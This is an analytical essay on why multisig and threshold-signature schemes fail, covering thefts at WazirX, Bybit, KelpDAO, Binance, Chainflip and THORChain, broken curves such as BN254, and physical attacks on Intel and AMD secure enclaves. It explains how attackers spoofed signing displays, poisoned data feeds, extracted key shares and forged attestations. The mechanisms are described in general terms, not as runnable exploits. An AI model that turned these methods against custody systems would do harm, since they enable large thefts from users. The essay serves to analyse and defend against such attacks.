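A signature proves that a key signed some data, but not that the key's owner understood it. Hardly anyone can read a raw blockchain transaction, so people rely on a program that displays it as an amount and a destination. Automated signers rely on a server for data about events on another blockchain. If k holders rely on the same program or server, whoever controls it can collect k genuine signatures at once. The effective threshold is then one, even if the holders work for different companies and guard their keys perfectly.

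### WazirX, July 2024

WazirX, an Indian cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $235 million on 18 July 2024 from a Safe multisig that needed four of six signatures. According to Halborn, a blockchain security firm, WazirX held five of the keys on small devices called hardware wallets, and Liminal, a custody company in Singapore, held the sixth in a tamper-resistant hardware security module (HSM). Both kinds of device store keys and sign without revealing them. Liminal also supplied the platform on which WazirX's staff prepared and approved transactions.

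According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, a transaction typically needed three approvals from WazirX and one from Liminal. But the 4-of-6 contract did not enforce this split. It accepted any four signatures, so WazirX could have met the threshold with four of its own five keys.

That day three WazirX keys and Liminal's key signed a transaction the attacker wanted. Invezz's *WazirX cyber attack update* (2024) reported that WazirX suspected within hours that someone had swapped the transaction's contents to take control of the wallet. The two companies disagree about where the swap happened.

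On the day of the theft, WazirX blamed Liminal's interface, writing that what it showed did not match what the transaction contained. A week later, Inc42's *WazirX’s Crypto Heist* reported that the exchange's preliminary investigation had found no sign that its signers' machines had been compromised. WazirX also said that Liminal's whitelist of approved destination addresses should have blocked the transaction.

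Liminal blamed WazirX's computers. Its *Update on WazirX Incident* says that three of the exchange's devices returned signatures for a different transaction from the one the platform had sent them. Two attempted payments ended in an error message and a third failed on the blockchain, but each left the attacker with a valid signature on the malicious transaction. Liminal's platform could refuse to use a signature but could not cancel it. Once the attacker had three signatures, the fourth came from Liminal's key.

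Liminal says that its key signs once the client has supplied enough valid signatures, and that the attacker's transaction showed legitimate details in the fields Liminal checked against its policies. The fourth signature therefore added little protection. If each holder has an independent 5% risk of compromise, the chance that an attacker gets at least four of the six keys is 0.0086%. If Liminal's key signs whatever three WazirX keys have signed, the attacker needs only three of the five WazirX keys, and the chance is 0.12%, about 13 times higher.

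Liminal says its platform had already received two signatures that did not match the transactions it had sent out, and that it still signed later, which reflects badly on Liminal too. WazirX's staff seem to have taken the first error for a glitch, because a second employee then tried to make the same kind of payment.

Outside reviews did not settle where the breach occurred. WazirX hired the security firm Mandiant, and Liminal hired the auditor Grant Thornton. AlexaBlockchain, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that each firm found no evidence of a breach at its client. Both may have been right about the machines they examined, but neither finding explains what showed three people a false transaction. Delhi police later complained that Liminal had not fully supplied the technical records they wanted. The governments of the United States, Japan and South Korea have blamed North Korea for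 the theft.

If WazirX is right, the attacker needed to compromise only one company's interface to deceive every signer. If Liminal is right, the attacker needed to compromise three machines, all belonging to WazirX. Liminal concedes that nobody knows how the attacker got all three signatures, so a single break-in at WazirX might have been enough. No key left its device in either account.

A second check on the same computer would probably not have helped. Liminal compares the WazirX theft with one at Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender that lost about $50 million in October 2024. Radiant's signers used both an interface and a simulator, a program that predicts what a transaction will do. They still approved the malicious transaction because the attackers had compromised the computers they used to view the results. Liminal has an interest in this comparison because it places the fault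 with the signers' machines. Even so, two programs displayed on one infected computer are not independent checks.

### Bybit, February 2025

The facts of the Bybit theft are much clearer, because Bybit and its supplier reached the same conclusion. On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which holds funds that the exchange doesn't need every day. The transaction actually gave the attacker control of the wallet. The attacker then took about 400,000 ETH, worth roughly $1.5 billion, in what was the largest cryptocurrency theft until October 2026.

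The wallet was a Safe multisig. Safe supplied both the contract on the blockchain and a website where signers propose, read and approve transactions. At Bybit the attackers had altered the website, while the contract worked correctly, as it had at WazirX.

Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, examined the signers' computers and found altered code that had come from Safe's website. The code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, and somebody replaced it with a clean version about two minutes after the theft. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Safe, which investigated with Mandiant, traced the alteration to the compromised laptop of one of its developers and found no flaw in its contracts. On 26 February, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean activity that it calls TraderTraitor.

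The wallet's safety therefore depended on one person who did not work for Bybit and held none of its keys, so a list of key holders would not have identified that person. Spreading the keys among unrelated companies would not have helped if they had all approved transactions on Safe's website. Many other organisations used the same website, but the malicious code did not alter their transactions, so they had nothing unusual to notice.

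Bybit's signers used hardware wallets, which protected the keys but could not show them plainly what they were signing. A hardware wallet often displays only the transaction's fingerprint, a long string of letters and digits that people can't interpret. But a signer can calculate the intended transaction's fingerprint on another computer, using a program from another supplier, and refuse to sign if the two strings differ. This check takes a few minutes per signature, and an attacker would have to compromise both suppliers or both computers to defeat it.

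Not every signer has to use a different display. An attacker who controls one display needs to deceive k signers with it, so the attack fails if no more than k−1 holders use any one display. With n holders, that takes at least n/(k−1) displays, rounded up:

| Scheme | Most holders who can safely use one display | Fewest displays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-of-6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 3 |
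| 7-of-9 | 6 | 2 |

Meeting this condition raises the effective threshold for displays from one to two, but not to k, because two compromised displays may reach enough signers. Higher thresholds help here too, though as usual they reduce availability.

The rule also works only if signers stop when they see a mismatch. If Liminal's account of WazirX is accurate, the signers there saw error messages and carried on.

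### KelpDAO, April 2026

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited. Its bridge carried rsETH between blockchains using LayerZero, a messaging system that lets each application choose its own verifiers. These verifiers, which LayerZero calls "decentralized verifier networks" or DVNs, do the same job as the validators on Ronin's bridge. On 18 April 2026 KelpDAO's bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, because its verifier had signed a statement confirming a transfer that never took place.

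The bridge required only one verifier, which was run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the system. That verifier was a multisig of several servers, each with its own key. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) states that investigators found no evidence of key theft. The servers used their real keys to sign a false statement because they had all read the same false account of the other blockchain.

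The servers got their information from RPC nodes, the same kind of server that Ronin's attacker used to get the fifth signature. LayerZero Labs ran two of these nodes in separate regions and also used an outside provider. The attackers tricked a LayerZero developer and used that person's access to tamper with both internal nodes. They then knocked the outside provider offline, and the signing service kept running on data from only the two nodes they controlled.

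Keeping the nodes in two regions would have protected LayerZero Labs from a fire or a power cut, but not from someone who could reach both regions with one developer's login. Here, too, the check depended on the same source as the thing it was meant to check. The altered nodes kept giving the company's monitoring tools correct answers, so the tools did not reveal the tampering.

The attackers knocked the outside provider offline, which suggests that its correct answers would have got in the way. The outage began at 16:30 and the theft happened at 17:35, so the signing service ran for about an hour without its only outside source. If it had stopped signing when that source disappeared, the attack would have caused a lockout, with customers waiting for their transfers, instead of a theft. Many services switch to whatever sources remain because stopping annoys users, but when a signer does this,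 an attacker who can't corrupt a source can achieve much the same result by knocking it offline.

Ahmadvand and colleagues give a bridge their lowest score, regardless of its other strengths, if its signers rely on a single or undocumented data provider or keep going when a check fails.

### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero Labs and KelpDAO blamed each other. LayerZero Labs writes that KelpDAO's bridge had required two verifiers and that its owner reduced the number to one. According to a report on Index.vn, KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that KelpDAO had received confirmation that the setting was appropriate.

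Both claims may be true. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, notes that LayerZero's best-practice guidance recommended several verifiers, but its default reference materials included set-ups with one. In May, LayerZero Labs acknowledged that allowing the single-verifier setting had been a mistake (Whale Alert, *LayerZero discloses RPC poisoning by Lazarus Group behind $292M KelpDAO hack*, 2026).

The account that could change the bridge's verifiers had only one key. Whoever held that key could reduce two verifiers to one without anyone else's agreement, so the effective threshold was at most one even with two verifiers in place. LayerZero Labs now recommends a multisig for such accounts.

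Ahmadvand and colleagues point out that the number of verifiers was public on the blockchain before the theft, so outsiders could have seen part of the problem. But the blockchain did not show which nodes the verifier read, or that one developer's login could reach both internal nodes. Even if the bridge had listed two verifiers, someone checking it would still have needed to ask each operator where it got its data.

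### Why more verifiers need their own feeds

LayerZero Labs argues that one more independent verifier would have forced the attackers to break into two organisations' systems at the same time. That is right if the second verifier really is independent. But any number of extra verifiers reading the same two nodes would have seen the same fictional transfer and signed it. Even if they were honest and their keys were safe, they would have had no way to know that the transfer was false.

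A second verifier with its own node has a separate copy of the other blockchain. The transfer does not appear on that copy, so the verifier does not sign, and if the bridge requires both signatures, it does not release the money. The attacker has to corrupt both copies. Knocking the second verifier's node offline doesn't help, provided that the verifier stops signing when it can't read the blockchain.

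The figures in the table are illustrative. Each data feed has a 5% chance of corruption, and each verifier's signing system has a separate 5% chance of compromise. The bridge requires every verifier to sign. In the last column, each verifier also has a 5% chance of being out of service when a customer wants to make a transfer.

| Verifiers required | Theft, all using one feed | Theft, each with its own feed | At least one verifier out of service |
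|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 5% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.95% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5.01% | 0.093% | 14% |
| 5 | 5.00003% | 0.0009% | 23% |

With a shared feed, the second verifier removes almost half of the risk, because an attacker can no longer succeed by breaking into one signing system. Further verifiers add almost no safety, since the risk can't fall below the feed's own 5%, but each is one more party that can hold up a transfer. With separate feeds, each additional verifier cuts the risk by a factor of about ten.

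Real feeds fall between these columns. Two verifiers may run their own nodes on servers rented from one cloud company, or they may buy data from the same commercial provider. A short outage at the shared supplier would only stop them both, but a successful intrusion there could deceive them both. The second column then gives a better estimate than the third, even though the verifiers would be listed as several unrelated companies.

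The same reasoning applies inside a single verifier. If the signing service had accepted any answer on which two of its three sources agreed, the two internal nodes would have outvoted the honest external one, and the attackers would not have needed to knock it offline. The threshold would have been two nodes but only one organisation, because the same organisation controlled both internal nodes.

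LayerZero Labs' changes after the theft address both levels. Its verifier now refuses to sign for any bridge that relies on it alone, and it requires agreement among several data sources that differ in provider, hosting and location. The company also plans to run a second, separately written program that must agree with the first. By default, LayerZero will require signatures from all of at least three verifiers. This default sets the number of verifiers, but each application still has to find out whether its verifiers read from different sources.

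KelpDAO has moved its bridge to Chainlink, which Ronin also chose. Each bridge may well be safer as a result. But as more bridges rely on Chainlink, a failure there could affect more of them at once, and spreading money across several bridges protects customers less.

A limit on how much can leave the bridge would also have helped, because it works even when every signer believes the same false information. Ahmadvand and colleagues estimate that a rate limit and an emergency stop would have held KelpDAO's loss to $1.04 million, assuming a $1 million allowance and a stop after one hour.

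### How much of the money goes this way

In seven of the 72 bridge incidents in that catalogue, attackers fed signers a forged event. Losses totalled $318 million, 92% of it from KelpDAO. Three of the seven happened in 2021 and four in the first seven months of 2026. Not all of them involved a corrupted data feed, because the category also covers software set up to accept an event it should have rejected, such as a THORChain relayer that identified a token only by its symbol.

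The catalogue covers only bridges, so it leaves out WazirX and Bybit, which were thefts from exchange wallets. Those two thefts took about $1.7 billion, compared with $1.095 billion for all eleven bridge thefts in which attackers obtained enough signer keys. Bybit accounts for most of the $1.7 billion, so the comparison can't tell us how often signers are deceived by a false display, but it does show that protecting keys alone would not prevent some of the largest losses.

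### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, more than four times the amount stolen from Bybit. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. Its own systems had signed the withdrawals. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers reached an internal wallet-signing service and bypassed the usual withdrawal process. Joshua Chu, a Hong Kong lawyer, suggested in The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) that they may have "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money". Binance did not say in its statement how many keys or approvals a withdrawal needed, so the theft is evidence about the danger of attackers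 controlling a signing system but not about thresholds. Deutscher (2026), in *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*, reports that it was unclear how the attackers had obtained the authorisation they used to take over the exchange's Ethereum wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's TraderTraitor group, which it had also blamed for the Bybit theft, and North Korea denied involvement.

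## Chainflip, 2026: one software flaw in a network of 150 validators

Sky Mavis blamed the Ronin theft on having too few validators. Chainflip, a service that swaps cryptocurrency on one blockchain for cryptocurrency on another, had far more. It keeps money for the swaps in vaults. Its validators hold shares of the vault keys and approve payments with threshold signatures. According to White, there were 150 validators, any 100 could sign, and the network replaced the key every three days. On 21 November 2026, somebody emptied two of the vaults.

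If each validator had an independent 5% risk of compromise, the chance of an attacker getting 100 of the 150 shares would be about 1 in 10⁹¹. Even at 50% each, it would be about 1 in 37,000.

Chainflip had fewer than 150 separate operators. *Proposal 008 Passed* (2026) reports a vote in September, when the network had 128 active nodes and a two-thirds majority was 85. One operator, Burnonomics, ran 14 nodes and another, SweetWater, ran four. If signing also needed 85 shares, an attacker who compromised both would have needed 67 more, so the effective threshold was at most 69 operators. The true figure may have been much lower, since other operators may also have run several nodes. But shared ownership, which explains the Ronin and Multichain thefts, does not seem to explain this one.

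### How a stranger reached the shares

The attack began the day before the theft, according to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026). At 11:00 UTC on 20 November the attacker registered as a new validator with the minimum stake, 20,500 of the network's FLIP tokens. The account never joined the active set, so it never received a key share. But a new validator has to communicate with the existing ones before it can join them, and from 11:07 they accepted the attacker's connections.

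Chainflip's investigation indicates that the attacker used this access to exploit a memory-safety flaw, a mistake in how a program handles its working memory. The flaw was in a third-party code library that the validator software used to communicate. The attacker ran code on validators' machines and copied the key shares stored there. With enough shares, the attacker could produce signatures without the network.

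At 06:41 on 21 November, 122.9 bitcoin left the Bitcoin vault. Half an hour later the Ethereum vault lost 520 ETH and about $4 million in dollar-pegged tokens, and another 10.5 bitcoin followed at 11:24. The losses totaled about $12.6 million, nearly everything the two vaults held. The signatures were valid, although the network had never requested them.

The first theft came less than 20 hours after the first connection. An attacker who had to trick a different employee at each of dozens of companies would have needed far longer. But a method that works on one machine probably works on every other machine with the same library, and the attacker can automate it, so the effective threshold for this flaw was one.

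In the first section's example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw brought the total risk of a 5-of-9 scheme to 0.103%. For a 100-of-150 scheme the total is 0.100%, so the extra 141 validators remove about 3% of the risk.

Recruiting many operators can also create new risks. Ronin had few validators, and some knew each other well, which is how one came to sign for another. Chainflip avoided this by letting anyone with the minimum stake apply, but that meant its validators had to accept connections from strangers.

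Shared software can also cause lockouts. In an audit of Chainflip, the security firm Trail of Bits found that a malicious minority could stop the network. It also found that anyone could crash the Chainflip engine, part of the validators' software. Fifty-one validators can block a 100-of-150 scheme by refusing to sign, but someone who can crash the program they all run can block it without any validator's cooperation.

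### What Chainflip has not disclosed

Chainflip published the first part of its account two days after the theft and cautioned that it had not confirmed every step. The account omits the number of shares the attacker took and the name of the library. If the scheme worked as designed, the attacker needed about 100 shares, or about 85 if the network was still the size it was in September. The attacker could have needed fewer machines than shares, because an operator may run several nodes on one computer.

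The company had sounded more certain in a message to the attacker, which White quotes. It claimed to have "identified the mechanism of key exposure" and prevented further attacks of the kind. EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026) reported on 27 November that Chainflip was still working out which users had lost money, and how much.

An automated monitor posted a warning at 06:49, eight minutes after the first theft. Chainflip was still testing the monitor, which had raised false alarms before, so it didn't alert anyone directly, and 52 minutes passed before a team member raised the alarm. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* describes this delay as more costly than the software flaw. That seems doubtful, because the Ethereum vault was empty 22 minutes after the warning, and the team took about an hour after its first responder came online to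 change the key that the vault accepted. Only a much faster response could have saved that money.

### THORChain, May 2026: one validator obtained the whole key

THORChain, another network for swapping coins between blockchains, lost about $10 million from one of its vaults on 15 May 2026. In a vault with 18 validators, 12 have to sign, so the scheme should withstand 11 dishonest ones. THORChain found that a single dishonest validator had rebuilt the whole private key.

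The attacker joined as an ordinary validator by putting up a bond, and contributed a deliberately malformed key when the vault was set up. Over the next two and a half days of attempts, the attacker made 864 signing attempts fail. Each failure leaked a little of the other validators' shares, until the attacker could work out the private key and move all the vault's money in one transaction.

The attack combined three weaknesses in the signing library, which THORChain had taken from Binance. Binance had fixed two of them in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain was running an older copy. Its team had reviewed the weaknesses and decided that none was urgent by itself. No published research had described how to combine them, and the team was already planning to replace the whole signing method. THORChain acknowledges that fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack.

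Chainflip's attacker had to get shares out of many validators' machines, whereas THORChain's attacker did not need to break into any, because the honest validators' software leaked their shares during normal signing. Having many validators did not protect THORChain's key because they all ran the same faulty library.

THORChain's report says the network's safeguards had nothing anomalous to catch, but it also says that one validator caused far more than its share of the signing failures and that tracking those failures would have given useful warning. Both may be right, because the safeguards watched for suspicious payments and there were none until the end.

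In both thefts the attacker signed without the network, so any checks that the validators' software made before signing made no difference. A withdrawal limit or delay still helps, but only if the vault itself enforces it. An Ethereum contract can do this, but an ordinary Bitcoin address pays anyone who has a valid signature.

Some of THORChain's divisions did protect funds. Other vaults had different keys, so the attacker would have had to repeat the attack on each one with another bonded validator. Coins on Solana and some other blockchains were safe because THORChain secured them with a different signature method.

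### What replacing keys can and cannot do

Shamir advised replacing shares often. Chainflip and THORChain went further and replaced the whole key about every three days. This protects against a thief who collects shares slowly, over several replacement periods. But the validators in each network all had the same flaw, which let the attackers work faster. Chainflip's attacker needed less than 20 hours and THORChain's needed two and a half days, so both finished before the key was replaced.

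Replacing the shares more often would give an attacker less time, but the new shares go to the same machines, so the attacker can copy them again unless somebody has fixed the flaw. At THORChain the attacker was one of the parties creating the key. A new key would have forced that attacker to start again but might not have kept them out.

Replacing a key also doesn't protect money that the old key can still move. Chainflip's new keys were active by 08:22 on the day of the theft. Three hours later, the thief used the stolen key to take the last 10.5 bitcoin. On Ethereum, Chainflip could set the vault's contract to accept a different key, but bitcoin stays under its address's key until someone moves it.

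Files are worse in this respect, because replacing the key doesn't protect encrypted copies already made. Anyone who has a copy and later gets the old key can still open it.

### Would different software have helped?

Liquid, a Bitcoin-linked network, had different software partly in place when it was robbed in September. Eleven of its 15 signers had to approve a withdrawal. Narula (2026), in *liquid hack*, explains that a software bug let the attacker create about 4,000 bitcoin's worth of Liquid's own tokens from nothing and exchange them for real bitcoin. The signers checked the request and approved it, and nobody stole a signing key. Narula thinks 10,000 or 100,000 signers would not have made a meaningful difference.

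She notes, however, that some of Liquid's nodes were apparently running an older version without the bug. They rejected the false transaction, and the network split in two. Five of 15 signers are enough to block an 11-of-15 scheme, so if five had been running the older version and refused to sign, the bitcoin would have stayed where it was. A few more signers with different software might have stopped the transfer, but simply adding signers would not have.

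THORChain was vulnerable because it had kept an old version of its library, while an attempt to fix something else seems to have introduced the bug in Liquid's software. Updating can therefore remove a flaw or add one. If operators update at different times, their machines won't all run the bad version at once, whether that is the old one or the new one.

Running separately written programs goes further. The table assumes 150 validators, split evenly among the programs, and a threshold of 100.

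| Programs in use | Flawed programs needed for theft | Validators that one flaw could stop | Could the rest still sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 150 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 75 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 38 | Yes |

With two programs, one flaw is no longer enough for a theft, but it can still stop the network. With three, one flaw can do neither, though the remaining 100 validators are exactly the number needed to sign.

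Three teams writing difficult code will make more mistakes than one, but a high threshold can absorb many of them. If a single program has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, so does a network that runs only that program. If three separate programs each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least two are flawed is 0.26%. Each would have to be nearly six times as likely to be flawed as the single program before the network was worse off. However, someone would have to deal with a flaw in one of the three programs much more often, and some of those flaws would expose a third of the shares.

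This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, but experiments have found that separate teams often make the same mistakes. The programs may also share components. Two validator programs by unrelated developers could both have included the networking library that failed at Chainflip, so a list of the programs would not show whether one flaw could affect them all.

### Shared mathematics

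Validators with different owners, machines and programs can still depend on the same mathematical assumption. The small RSA example from the first section is safe only if nobody can split the public number into its prime factors. Three shareholders held 12, 9 and 6, which together were equivalent to the secret power 7. Everyone can see the public number, 33, and the public power used to check signatures, 3. Anyone who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then find the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, so the attacker has the signing key without having approached any shareholder.

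Real public numbers are far too long to factor this way, and many signature schemes rely on other problems, often involving elliptic curves. But an attacker who could calculate the private key from the public key would defeat any threshold signature scheme, whether it had three shareholders or 150. A multisig would be a little safer because the attacker would have to calculate k keys instead of one, but if calculating one is feasible, calculating k usually is too. Shamir's secret sharing does not depend on a calculation being infeasible, because k−1 shares contain no information about the secret. If the secret is the key to an encrypted file, though, an attacker who can break the encryption can read the file without any shares.

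On 6 December 2026 researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, warned that BN254, a widely used elliptic curve, "should now be treated as insecure". White reports that they did not explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. Tornado Cash, a coin-mixing service like Blender.io, relies on BN254 for zero-knowledge proofs, which let users show they are entitled to withdraw money without revealing which deposit was theirs. Justin Drake thought there was a "material chance" that someone could drain the service with one forged proof. Tornado Cash held about $491 million, and two similar services that use the curve held about $96 million between them. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so the Foundation advised users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks.

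Cryptographers already knew that BN254 was weaker than intended. Many libraries had adopted it as a curve with 128-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. According to *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft internet standard, it provides no more than 100 bits. That makes an attack about 270 million times easier, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still an enormous number, so this weakness alone does not explain the warning.

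The Foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were unaffected. A day later, Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, reported that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had extended the concern to BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's validators use for their signatures, though no break of the curve is known. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had contrasted Ronin's nine validators with Ethereum's 300,000, but if someone could forge signatures on that curve, the 300,000 would offer no more protection than the nine.

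Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, the companies said, "have always existed". The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so the statement is not evidence against any particular curve or signature scheme. They do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public.

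Two companies reached such findings separately, which suggests that others could too, and a government or criminal group that did so first might keep it secret. The shareholders would see little sign of an attack, since nobody would have broken into their machines or taken their shares. Replacing the keys would not help, because the new ones would have the same mathematical weakness.

The two companies report that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. During such a move, a vault can require two signatures made by different methods, so that an attacker has to break both. The drawback is that losing either key locks the vault.

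THORChain is considering an arrangement of this sort, and the protection would depend on which methods it combines. The signature method used on Solana, which the May theft did not affect, differs from the one that failed, but both depend on elliptic curves. Requiring both would protect a vault if the library for one of them were also faulty, but perhaps not if someone found a better general way to solve elliptic-curve problems. Pairing one of them with a post-quantum method would protect against both risks.

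## Secure enclaves: one hardware flaw beneath many shareholders

Chainflip's attacker ran code on validators' machines and copied the key shares stored there. A validator's operator could have copied its share without an attack, because whoever runs a computer can normally read its memory. The chip industry's answer to both problems is the secure enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner.

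### What an enclave promises

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never receives. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. In a cloud, these might be Microsoft, Intel and a customer, respectively. Intel's SGX protects chosen parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others.

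Enclaves provide attestation, which lets a remote party check what software a machine is running. The processor signs a report on the software it loaded, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. A network can check the report and send the machine a secret only if the chip is genuine and the software is correct. The report doesn't show who owns the machine or, usually, where it is.

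Enclaves let a network give shares to operators it knows nothing about. The operators can use their shares and switch their machines off, but they can't read the shares or pool them in secret. The network therefore relies on the chip maker to be honest and competent, rather than on the operators to be honest. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments*, a 2022 survey, says it is probably safe to assume that manufacturers would not attack all their own products indiscriminately, but warns against ignoring the risk from them altogether. Even an honest maker can make a mistake, and every operator with the same chip then has the same flaw.

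How much an enclave helps depends on whether the network still chooses its operators carefully. Suppose a 5-of-9 scheme has nine unrelated operators, each with a 20% chance of being dishonest, and there is a 10% chance that operators can break into their own enclaves. The chance of theft is about 2% without enclaves and 0.2% with them. But if the network relies on enclaves and lets anyone join, a thief can register five of the nine machines. The thief's chance of success is then 10%, because the enclaves are the only protection left.

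### Three attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that read data from enclaves on server processors. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Tested on | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected data |
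| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |

All three need physical access to the server. TEE.fail also needs control of its operating system, which an operator has anyway.

The main weakness is how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a server processor turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text until the key changes. An attacker who watches the memory for long enough can recognise repeated values and work out some of them. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a step back that Intel made to protect up to a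 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium, the University of Birmingham and others, makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. SecurityWeek reported that the same group had done something similar in 2024 with $10 of equipment. Manufacturers can look for duplicate addresses when a machine starts, but the Battering RAM device creates them only afterwards.

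Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. The WireTap device only monitors memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it can be built from second-hand electronics. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, so attackers needed much less money than many networks had supposed.

TEE.fail extended the method to current machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, and could then use it to sign false reports for software running outside any enclave. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature that hides the encrypted data from other software. A shareholder's enclave would typically hold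 this kind of signing key.

### How Intel and AMD replied

Neither company disputed the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) puts all three attacks outside the scope of its products' protections. For the same reason, AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

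In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) rates its protection of secrecy against physical attack as only "partial" and says it offers none against an attacker who puts old data back into memory. It also says the encryption works against people who see the encrypted data once, but not against those who can watch it change. Programmers can mix random values into their data to make the patterns harder to spot, but this uses extra memory.

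A proper repair would require new hardware. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for better chips as unrealistic and proposes instead that enclaves of different kinds endorse one another.

### Networks that relied on enclaves

Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on three systems already in use.

BuilderNet helps assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and processes millions of dollars a month. Its operators run the software in Intel enclaves so that they can't see or exploit users' orders. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

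They also broke the protection of dstack, a software kit from the company Phala Network that lets developers run ordinary applications in Intel's enclaves. Two applications built on dstack, one of them an interface to a language model, passed their security checks while running unprotected.

Secret Network, which runs programs on private data, was the worst of the three because all its validators keep the same master key in their enclaves. The researchers extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge an attestation. The effective threshold was therefore one machine, however many validators there were.

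Since then, several blockchain networks have begun to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. They accept only enclaves in known cloud data centres, or only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure place. This makes it much harder for an attacker to attach a device to a machine at home. But the networks adopted enclaves to avoid trusting whoever holds the machine, and they now have to trust the cloud companies. If all the validators rent from the same company, the effective threshold is one company, as at Multichain.

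### When one attestation key matters to a whole network

An attacker who extracts a processor's attestation key from a spare server can use it to sign a report for any other computer. A network that trusts every valid report will then send that computer whatever secrets it gives new members, so one stolen key can affect machines the attacker has never touched.

| What a valid report gives the machine | What a thief gets from one extracted key | Machines to break for k shares |
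|---|---|---|
| The same master key as every other machine | Everything | 1 |
| A share, for anyone who registers | As many shares as the thief can register machines | 1 |
| A share, but only for processors on an approved list, one for each holder | One share, if the processor is on the list | k |
| No secret, because holders received their shares another way | Nothing | k |

The second row would cost a thief money on many networks, which require a deposit for each machine, as Chainflip did. But then the deposits are limiting the thief, and the network could have required them without enclaves.

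The third row assumes that the network checks which processor signed the report. The network also has to check that all the reports come from the same machine. Chuang and colleagues were able to pass off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own because nothing firmly tied the graphics processor's report to the forged report from the Intel processor.

A network might also refuse reports from a key once it learns the key was stolen. But if the machine is privately owned, the thief may be the owner, who has no reason to report the theft.

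### An attack without opening the server

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack needs no physical access, but the attacker must control the host machine and be able to replace its firmware, the low-level software that starts the processor. On many servers an administrator can replace the firmware remotely.

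AMD had designed its attestation so that a processor with old firmware could not pass for an updated one. A one-way calculation, called a hash, turns each chip's permanent secret into a chain of keys, and newer firmware gets a key earlier in the chain than older firmware does. Calculating the next key is easy but calculating the previous one is infeasible, so someone who breaks old firmware can't sign as new firmware.

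This protection fails if someone gets the permanent secret. Shen and Qin loaded old firmware, used a flaw in it to run their own code, and recovered the secret. With it, they could calculate every key in the chain and sign a convincing report for any version, including the latest.

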